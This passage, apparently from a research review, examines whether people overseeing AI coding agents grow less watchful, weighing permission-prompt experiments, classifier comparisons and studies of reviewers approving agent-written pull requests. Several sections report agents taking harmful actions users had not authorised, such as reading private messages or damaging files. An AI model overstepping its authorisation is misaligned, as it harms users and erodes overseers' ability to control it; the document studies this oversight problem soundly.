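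Some of the low-prevalence effect probably remains without feedback. If the average shift is 1.80 and feedback adds 0.97, experiments without feedback must still show a shift of roughly 0.8 or more. Radiologists don't learn after each mammogram whether they were right either, and they still missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

The feedback code reviewers get may also be one-sided. Someone will probably correct them if they object to sound code, but they may hear nothing if they approve faulty code. They would then learn that their objections are often mistaken and their approvals rarely are, which would lead them to adopt a stricter criterion for objecting even without feedback after every review.

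### Attempts to reduce the effect

The most successful remedies make targets seem more common. In the 2007 baggage experiment, Wolfe's group interrupted 1,000 searches at 2% prevalence with ten bursts of 40 searches at 50% prevalence, and gave feedback only during the bursts. The extra misses at low prevalence disappeared, but people raised more false alarms and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells found gains in sensitivity as well, and that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen searches.

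Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by spreading extra targets throughout the work. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. The experiment compared a version of this system with one in which a single person read each image and used the time saved to examine catch trials, which are images made to contain a target. The catch trials raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%, and participants received feedback on each catch trial. Both systems involved the same total workload.

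The participants, mainly students, searched for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other. In both experiments, they appeared to find more targets with catch trials. But with the tumour-like discs, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity showed no sign of improving over double screening. Chen and Howe concluded they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The equivalent for a software team would be to drop the second reviewer and use the time saved to give the remaining reviewer a stream of seeded errors.

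Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got better results with a similar method. They scattered probe trials, extra displays with a known target, among ordinary searches for letters. Detection in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, without an increase in false alarms. Telling people whether they had found the probe helped but was not essential, which suggests that probes work mainly by making people expect more targets.

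The benefit did not extend to targets that never appeared in the probes. When participants searched for both Ts and Os but every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this, as it showed that probes made people look sooner at shapes that resembled the more common probe but did not make them inspect more of the display before giving up. By the same logic, a team that seeds only one kind of security flaw might teach its reviewers to look only for that flaw.

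The two studies probably differ on false alarms because they used different targets. A letter T is unmistakable once somebody looks at it, so people can search more eagerly without reporting things that aren't there. A blurred disc looks much like the background, so people who become readier to report one will also report more patches of background. Many coding errors are more like the disc, because a strange-looking line may be a mistake or a deliberate workaround.

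Airports already use a form of probe. Software projects a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screeners when they have spotted it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it. Governments keep the performance data secret, so outside researchers can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the projected threats.

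Changing what people believe about their own performance can also increase false alarms. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms at 4% prevalence. Some received false reports that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice as many as most people. They then missed fewer cancers than volunteers who received no reports, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. In another experiment, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the instructions emphasised the medical importance of the task, a remedy a company could use without deceiving anyone.

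### Does the effect carry over to code?

Direct evidence on this question is missing. The 29 publications that Caruso and colleagues analyzed used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters. None used program code or text written by AI. The analysis covered only visual search, so a relevant experiment on code review could exist outside it.

Code reviewers look for many kinds of fault at once, which could make the problem worse. In visual search, how well people find a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In one of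 the 2007 baggage experiments, adding a water bottle to 44% of the searches did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, a reviewer who often corrects an agent's variable names may be no better prepared for a rare flaw in how the program checks passwords.

Some coding errors are also unlike anything the reviewer is looking for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for small white lung nodules. Researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla in the scans, and only four of 24 radiologists reported it. Wolfe also describes how finding one target can make people less likely to report another in the same image. A reviewer who has already found one problem in a pull request might similarly overlook a more serious one further down.

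Reviewers can run tests, and a test is as likely to catch an error when errors are rare as when they are common. Tests thus protect against the low-prevalence effect for the errors they cover. But they also make errors rarer in the changes that people review. If 20 of 1,000 changes contain an error and automated tests stop 15 of them before review, the reviewer faces five errors in 985 changes, and the prevalence falls from 2% to about 0.5%. The tests missed these five errors, so a person may find them harder to notice too.

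The size of the effect will depend on how much the agent improves. Most search experiments compare a prevalence of about 50% with one between 2% and 5%, and larger gaps shift the criterion more. An agent whose error rate falls from 20% to 2% would therefore probably cause a smaller shift than the laboratory average. Few experiments have tested prevalences between 10% and 30%, where such an agent would start, or below 1%, where a very reliable agent's rate of serious errors might be.

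## Do people check an agent's actions less as they get used to it?

Someone who works with a coding agent all day may answer hundreds of permission prompts, and nearly all are for harmless actions. These prompts are therefore a good place to check whether long runs of harmless requests make people less watchful.

### One dangerous command per tester

In the most direct test so far, an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a planted dangerous command. The testers, recruited by a research vendor, knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. The experiment changed only the text displayed in the prompt, so approving it did no harm.

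Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. By these counts, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it let through. Testers were less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it caught, which is a problem for a team that relies on human approval to catch a classifier's mistakes.

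The detection rate in ordinary work could be quite different. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so those who assumed the test environment was safe had little reason to refuse a command. It is also unclear how many could read shell commands fluently, because Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" while the chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". On the other hand, the planted commands were plainly dangerous. The real incidents Anthropic describes often looked like sensible problem-solving that went beyond what the user had authorised, which is probably harder to spot.

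People did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time. They read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, 39% of the actions were unwanted, and the study took about 11 minutes.

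One comparison in Yan's study doesn't fit the idea that people miss unwanted actions because those actions are rare and the prompts are repetitive. In another group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants saw fewer prompts, and a larger share were for unwanted actions, yet they blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18. The sessions may have been too short for repetition to matter. Some participants may also have welcomed actions they hadn't asked for, since more than 80% in both groups approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

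### Fewer refusals after 50 prompts

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed about the same, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise.

Anthropic does not give the number of testers behind either percentage. If every tester belonged to one of these two groups, an overall rate of 13.6% would imply about 300 testers in the late group, about 15 of whom refused. The late group would be smaller if many testers fell between the two. Even with only 100 testers and five refusals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

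The experiment varied how many prompts people had already answered, not the agent's reliability. But people also learn that an agent is reliable by seeing a run of harmless prompts. A tester might start with no idea how common dangerous commands are. After n safe commands, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from repeated outcomes, would put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 ÷ (n + 2). That is 14% after five commands and about 2% after 50. A tester who reasoned this way would have much less reason to be suspicious late in the session.

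Several other explanations predict the same decline. Testers may have been tired, in which case a break would restore their vigilance even though they had learned nothing new about the agent. They may have become habituated, responding less to the prompts after seeing them repeatedly. They may also have realised during the session that nothing they approved in the test environment had consequences.

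The decline could also reflect who reached the later prompts. Anthropic says the swap happened "partway through each session" but not whether its position was random. If the vendor made the swap after a fixed time, people who click quickly would have answered more prompts by then. For example, careful testers might refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 3%, however many prompts they have seen. If 82% of the early group and 12% of the late group were careful, the refusal rates would be 17% and 5% without anyone becoming less vigilant. Such extreme sorting seems unlikely, but milder sorting could account for part of the decline. Choosing the position at random would remove most of this problem, although people who never reached a fiftieth prompt would still be missing from the late group.

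The laboratory evidence on longer runs of success is mixed too. In the life-support experiment, people were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or needed stronger evidence before they objected.

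Anthropic had a commercial interest in a poor result for human review, because it published the result to justify replacing manual approval by default. It also chose what to compare. In the same article, Anthropic claimed that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the figures with Anthropic as the source, so it adds no independent support. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. In March, Anthropic had conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

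### What a 97% approval rate can reveal

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from people with their own projects at stake, but it doesn't reveal the detection rate. Some refusals may be of harmless prompts, which the earlier formula for approvals left out. If p is the share of prompts that deserve refusal and f is the share of harmless prompts that people refuse anyway, then

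refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The refusal rate is 3%, and the other three quantities are unknown. These invented cases, each with 1,000 prompts and 30 refusals, show that very different values of d fit the same data.

| Prompts that deserved refusal | Of these, refused | Harmless prompts refused | Detection rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 100% |
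| 5 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

The approval rate limits the detection rate, d, only if more than 3% of prompts deserve refusal. If 10% do, people catch at most 30% of them. The true share is probably much lower. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 10,000 real actions that agents took for its employees, the classifier blocked about 0.4%, and Anthropic counted these as false alarms. If so, the last two rows of the table are closest to reality, and in those rows d could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

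The approval rate has also risen, from the 93% Anthropic reported in March to 97% in August. People may have become less careful, the agents may have made fewer objectionable requests, or a different mix of people may have been answering the prompts.

These percentages exclude actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. If bad actions are as common in those sessions as in others, even perfect reviewers could refuse at most 75% of all bad actions.

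There is good evidence that people check fewer actions in advance than they used to, but greater reliability may not be the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributed 80 of them partly to users who had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A user may therefore read a harmful command carefully and still approve it without knowing what it would do.

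Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier approves actions. These are errors that escaped review, but the comparison is between people and a classifier, so it doesn't show whether people check less as they gain experience. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given their agents different work.

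### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The 39% rate at least shows that users in general don't habitually accept everything the agent proposes.

But plans also give people more to object to, because a plan contains many decisions, while a single command is usually one small step in a task the user has already requested. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes before the agent starts work. People would therefore reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for plans either without knowing how many deserved rejection.

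Plans also appear less often than commands and are easier to read. Someone might study the plan and then approve the commands that carry it out with little checking. That may be a sensible use of effort as long as the agent follows the plan, but the reviewer could miss a command that departs from it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The changes in Anthropic's experiment happened within one session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, provides evidence over months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working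 until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the higher interruption rate is a sign that experienced users are still watching.

A less favourable reading is that people stop approving actions because nothing has gone wrong yet, and that the extra interruptions do not make up for the lost checks. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, and only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same mix holds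 for experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That would be worrying only if many of those turns contained errors.

Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate even if users don't watch more closely. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn of a given length, they have an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of interrupting one twice as long. Experienced users may well have longer turns, because they approve more actions automatically and may attempt harder tasks.

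Monitoring works less well for actions that nobody can undo, so approval in advance matters most for these. A user who notices a bad edit can stop the agent and restore the file, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Both readings may be wrong if the experienced users already differed from the others when they started. The study measured automatic approval only among users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people whose agent damaged something early on may have stopped using it. The average rate of automatic approval would then rise with experience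 even if no individual changed. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would avoid this problem.

Anthropic mentions two more possible causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people discovering the settings and choosing what they had always wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which would require more interruptions. The study shows that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they catch a smaller share of the agent's errors.

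### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more relevant to the question because they include the agent's success rate. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that people gave the agent more freedom and got better results.

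To know whether people became less watchful, we would need the number of interventions per error. Interventions fell by 39%, so people intervened less often per error only if errors fell by less than 39%. We can't work that out from the doubled success rate alone, because the fall in failures depends on the initial success rate.

| Success rate | Failure rate | Fall in failures | Interventions per failure, if interventions fell by 39% |
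|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 80% → 60% | 25% | Down 19% |
| 28% → 56% | 72% → 44% | 39% | Unchanged |
| 45% → 90% | 55% → 10% | 82% | More than tripled |

Even the true starting rate would not show whether engineers became less attentive. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over all sessions. A failed task may contain a dozen errors, and a successful one may contain several that someone corrected. Interventions also include changes of mind and answers to the agent's questions. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is a change in effort, and we would expect it from attentive engineers with a better agent as well as from complacent ones.

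### Practitioners' accounts

Interviews and surveys can help explain why people approve prompts, which usage records can't show. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones.

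The survey also asked about reliability separately from familiarity, and 31.8% of respondents said they pay less attention once the agent has performed reliably several times. This is the most direct evidence that reliability itself reduces scrutiny of coding agents, although it comes from a minority and concerns effort, not missed errors. However, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they may miss few of the most harmful actions even if they approve the rest with little review.

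Time pressure can also make people check less, even when the agent has not changed. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that a tool should not treat it as evidence of what the user wants.

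These accounts depend on what people notice and are willing to admit. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. In the much smaller study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said so, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. They also suspect that more people have become less careful than said so.

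Many practitioners don't rely on approval prompts alone. In the full survey sample, 73.9% said they manually review the changes an agent makes, and 52.3% of those asked about oversight said they check the result once the agent has finished. Reviewing afterwards can catch code errors that a careless approval let through, but it cannot restore a deleted database.

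## Do individual reviewers become more lenient towards agents' code?

Researchers have to follow the same reviewers over time to learn whether people also examine finished code less carefully as they get used to an agent, and few have done so. The main attempt, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu et al., June 2026), tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents.

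Their data come from AIDev, a public collection that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It covers five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Li and colleagues identified the agents' pull requests by signs such as the account name or a line crediting Claude. The 400 reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews of agents' work over about seven months of 2025.

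Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and split them into an early and a late half. They also divided the reviews into ten steps of experience, called deciles. The first decile pools people's earliest reviews of agents' code, and the last pools their latest.

| Measure | Early half | Late half | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
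| Reviews that request changes | about 8.9% | about 6.7% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | – | – | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | – | – |

The paper's text describes the fall in change requests from 11.2% to 5.6% as the difference between the halves, but its table shows that these figures are for the first and last deciles. The figures above for each half are averages of five deciles. The rise in approvals is also about twice as large between the first and last deciles (14.5 percentage points) as between the halves (6.7 points), because those deciles are the two ends of the trend.

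Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. Most of those who didn't change had approved either nothing (52 people) or everything (5 people).

These percentages are weak evidence about any particular reviewer. The median reviewer did 17 reviews, so one extra approval moves the rate for one half by more than ten points. If someone approves a third of the time throughout, chance alone would make their two halves differ with a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the 25 that Yu and colleagues observed. The average is much more reliable. Across 400 people, the 95% confidence interval for the mean change is roughly four to nine points, so the typical reviewer in this sample probably approved more often later on.

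### What the approval rate measures

In the first decile, 28% of reviews approved, 11% requested changes, and 61% only commented. By the last decile, comment-only reviews had fallen to 52%. Approvals rose by 14.5 points, of which 8.9 came from fewer comment-only reviews and 5.6 from fewer requests for changes.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, and one pull request can receive several. If a reviewer leaves comments in three reviews of an agent's pull request and approves it in the fourth, the rate is 25%. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments before approval, the rate is 50%, even though the reviewer approved both.

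This matters most for Copilot, whose pull requests most reviewers in the study had reviewed. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed a filtered version of the same data and counted an average of 4.94 reviews per Copilot pull request, compared with 1.39 for Codex. They also found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that people merged stayed roughly level. Yet Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose most clearly for Copilot. Fewer rounds of comments per pull request would explain both results, as would a steady arrival of new, stricter reviewers who offset the growing leniency of the experienced ones.

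Comments don't always report faults. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), summarising earlier findings by Duma and colleagues, says that people who take part in agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. Someone who has learned to describe a task fully at the start has less steering to do later.

### Better code or weaker review?

To interpret the fall in change requests, we would need to know how many of the pull requests were faulty. Suppose that each pull request gets one review, and that reviewers request changes whenever they notice a fault and never otherwise. The share of reviews that request changes is then p × d, the error rate times the detection rate. If 16% of the early pull requests were faulty and reviewers caught 70% of the faults, they would have requested changes on 11.2%, as they did in the first decile. Several invented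 sequels lead to the 5.6% in the last decile:

| Case, per 1,000 pull requests | Faulty | Detection rate (d) | Change requests | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 160 | 70% | 112 | 48 |
| Agent improves, review unchanged | 80 | 70% | 56 | 24 |
| Agent unchanged, review weakens | 160 | 35% | 56 | 104 |
| Some of both | 112 | 50% | 56 | 56 |

The number of escaped errors halves in one case and more than doubles in another. The reviewers' records would look the same in both cases, and the study has no measure of code quality to distinguish them.

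Reviewers might also notice as many faults as before but fix half of them themselves instead of asking the agent to do it. Change requests would again fall to 56, and the number of escaped errors would stay at 48. This is a realistic possibility. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. For 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it.

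### Easier changes and general leniency

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so the rise probably wasn't due to agents submitting shorter changes later in the year, which people might have approved more often without becoming less strict.

Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a short change to a login system can be riskier than a long one to the documentation. The type of task also matters. Pinna and colleagues found that people accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. They also found that new features made up a growing share of Copilot's and Devin's work over the period, so an easier mix of tasks is less likely to explain the rise for those two agents. We can't tell from this whether the agents became better at each type of task.

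To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient towards all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for human code fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. The rate for agents' code started lower, at 30.7%, and reached 41.7% in July.

The fall for human code may be partly an artefact. The July figure was lower still, at 22.2%, but it is based on only 207 reviews. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the human pull requests in AIDev from January to June, so the July reviews must be of pull requests left over from earlier months, which were probably more contentious than usual. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the share of human pull requests merged dipped only slightly and temporarily, staying between 84.0% and 85.6% across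 four successive quarters.

Still, nothing suggests that approval of human code rose, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is less useful for telling whether agents improved or review weakened. Approvals would rise only for agents' code if agents improved and human programmers didn't, but also if reviewers became complacent about agents in particular. The monthly figures are also limited because they compare whole populations. Only 728 people in the data reviewed both kinds of code, and the mix of agents changed when Codex and Copilot entered the data in May.

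Yu and colleagues also compared agents, reasoning that if one agent's improvement had caused the trend, the same people's approvals would have risen only for that agent. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). Approvals fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers.

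The similarity does count against a story in which a single agent improved. But the paper itself says that the agents all received updates during 2025, and if they all improved, approvals would rise for all of them. The similarity also disappears in the larger sample of repeat reviewers:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
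| Devin | 95 | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Copilot is the only agent whose interval excludes zero. The other agents' estimates are too imprecise to show whether reviewers changed in the same way for every agent. Pinna and colleagues, who counted merged pull requests instead of approvals, found a steady improvement only for Devin, whose share of pull requests merged rose from about 60% to 80%.

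### Experience and the calendar

Approvals might rise because agents improve from month to month or because reviewers change as they gain experience. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers. The model predicted approval from the date, which should reflect improvements in agents, and the number of reviews the person had done, which should reflect experience. The coefficient for experience averaged 0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for the date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. They concluded that experience drives the rise in approvals.

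That conclusion is hard to draw from this data, because each person's review count can only go up over time. If someone reviews one pull request every Monday, their tenth review always falls in the tenth week, and no model can separate the effect of ten reviews from the effect of ten weeks. Separating them requires people who work at an uneven pace, such as someone who does 15 reviews in a week and then takes a month off. With a median of 17 reviews per person, few people can have provided much information for separating the two effects. The coefficients are also hard to compare because, unless the researchers rescaled them, one is per review and the other is per day. Over 100 days, −0.007 per day adds up to −0.7, which is as large as the effect of about six reviews.

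The period is also shorter than seven months for most reviewers. In the data that Pinna and colleagues analysed, Copilot's pull requests span only 11 weeks and Codex's 12, so the early and late halves of a typical Copilot reviewer's reviews would be a few weeks apart. That leaves less time for the agent to improve, which favours an explanation based on the reviewer, but also less time for reviewers to form habits. These were also the first weeks in which people used the product.

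Even if a study perfectly separated the effect of experience from that of the date, an effect of experience would not necessarily mean that reviewers had become more lenient. In the single-developer workflow that Raida and Hou describe, the reviewer will often be the person who gave the agent the task. With practice, people learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them. The error rate in the work they receive then falls, even if the model never changes and they read every line as closely as before.

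The choice of sample may also have added to the trend. AIDev contains reviews by 2,494 people, and Yu and colleagues kept the 400 with at least ten. Reviewers who found an agent's work getting worse, or never found it useful, had less reason to continue to ten reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a pattern across projects that could arise in the same way. In a sample of performance fixes written by agents, projects accepted 37% when they had never dealt with the agent, 31% when they had dealt with it but merged none of its work, and 70% when they had merged 20 or more of its pull requests. Success with an agent may lead people to accept more of its work, but projects that like an agent's work are also more likely to keep using it.

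### Waiting time and reading time

The median time between an agent opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues think reviewers let the work wait longer and then spent less time inspecting it, rather than reading it more carefully.

The figure supports neither reading, because latency runs from when the pull request opens to when the reviewer submits a review, so it includes nights, meetings, other work and the queue of earlier requests. If an agent opens a pull request at six in the evening and a reviewer glances at it for two minutes at nine the next morning, the latency is about 15 hours. If a reviewer starts on a new pull request at once and studies it for an hour, the latency is one hour. When a reviewer returns to the same pull request for a second look, latency is still measured from the original opening.

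A longer queue is a plausible cause of the increase, and Yu and colleagues suggest it, along with changes in the time of day when agents submit work. But we can't tell from a longer queue how long people read once they start. The paper also reports no significant relationship between a review's latency and whether it ended in approval.

In a study of a company that told its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues used a narrower measure, the time from the first human review to merging. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This measure excludes the initial wait for a reviewer but still includes time spent waiting for replies and revisions. Measuring reading time would require recording when a reviewer has the changes open and is working through them.

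### The argument for habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. Reviewers may have learned, with good reason, to trust the agents, they may have become more lenient because their workload was growing, or they may have become habituated and approved code by reflex. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause, but they favour a combination of habituation and growing workload.

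Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that reviewers wrote fewer comments, especially those whose approval rate rose (the correlation between the two changes was −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review on average, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote no fewer. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would "approve more but maintain inspection depth".

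Review comments mostly record what the reviewer found or wanted changed, so they don't measure how deeply the reviewer inspected the code. A reviewer may study a flawless pull request for an hour and leave no comments.

Reviewers also tend to write less when they approve, so the fall in comments adds little to what the approval rate already showed. If approvals never came with comments and every other review averaged 1.4 comments throughout the study, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would lower the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, almost exactly the fall that Yu and colleagues observed. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments each, the same rise would still account for about two thirds of the fall. It would also produce a negative correlation between approvals and comments.

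The premise about inspection depth is also doubtful. Calibration usually means matching both trust and effort to the agent's reliability, so a well-calibrated reviewer may well read less closely as faults become rarer. Reading less closely would be complacency only if reviewers cut back more than the agents' actual error rate justified, and that rate is unknown.

Even in the last decile, nearly 58% of reviews requested changes or left comments without approving, so the late reviews don't look much like reflexive approval either.

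### A follow-up and other studies over time

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it has the same lead author and uses the same data, so it isn't independent. The researchers analysed 10,104 comments to test whether reviewers' comments became less substantive with experience, as one would expect if reviewers were putting in less effort. They found no decline. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first decile and 17.5 in the last. The share that asked a question or proposed a specific action went from 73% to 71%, and references to particular files, lines or names in the code were about as frequent as before. When people did comment, their comments were apparently as useful as before.

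In the follow-up, Yu, Liu and Zhang also used a language model to compare the content of each person's earlier and later comments, and found that they differed more than they would if the order were random. They present this as a possible way to detect habituation, but moving to a different part of a project would also change what someone writes about. The program they trained on these differences learned only to tell late comments from early ones. It scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "late".

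The follow-up is more cautious than the original paper on the main question. It describes the shift in approvals as small and acknowledges that the agents may really have improved. It also says that the shift's importance depends on how many defects turned up after merging, which AIDev does not record.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review was falling, and contrasts this with the weakening oversight that Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings can be true, since people could be looking at more of the agents' changes while catching a smaller share of the errors in each. The paper also warns that such trends can reverse depending on reasonable choices of method, such as whether to count the person who set the agent to work as an independent reviewer.

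In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Over those six months, how the engineers felt they divided their effort shifted modestly from writing code towards checking it. But someone can spend a larger part of the day checking code while giving each change less attention.

He and colleagues have the longest record, 28 months at a single company. The median reviewer there wrote about three reviews with a comment each month, and that number hardly changed as AI use spread, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests per reviewer also roughly doubled. He and colleagues found a similar gap when they aligned individual developers by the month each began using AI.

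Reviewers with a fixed amount of time for detailed review would produce this pattern even if their trust in the code never changed. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. If growing trust in AI-written code were the main cause of the pattern, one would expect them to draw fewer.

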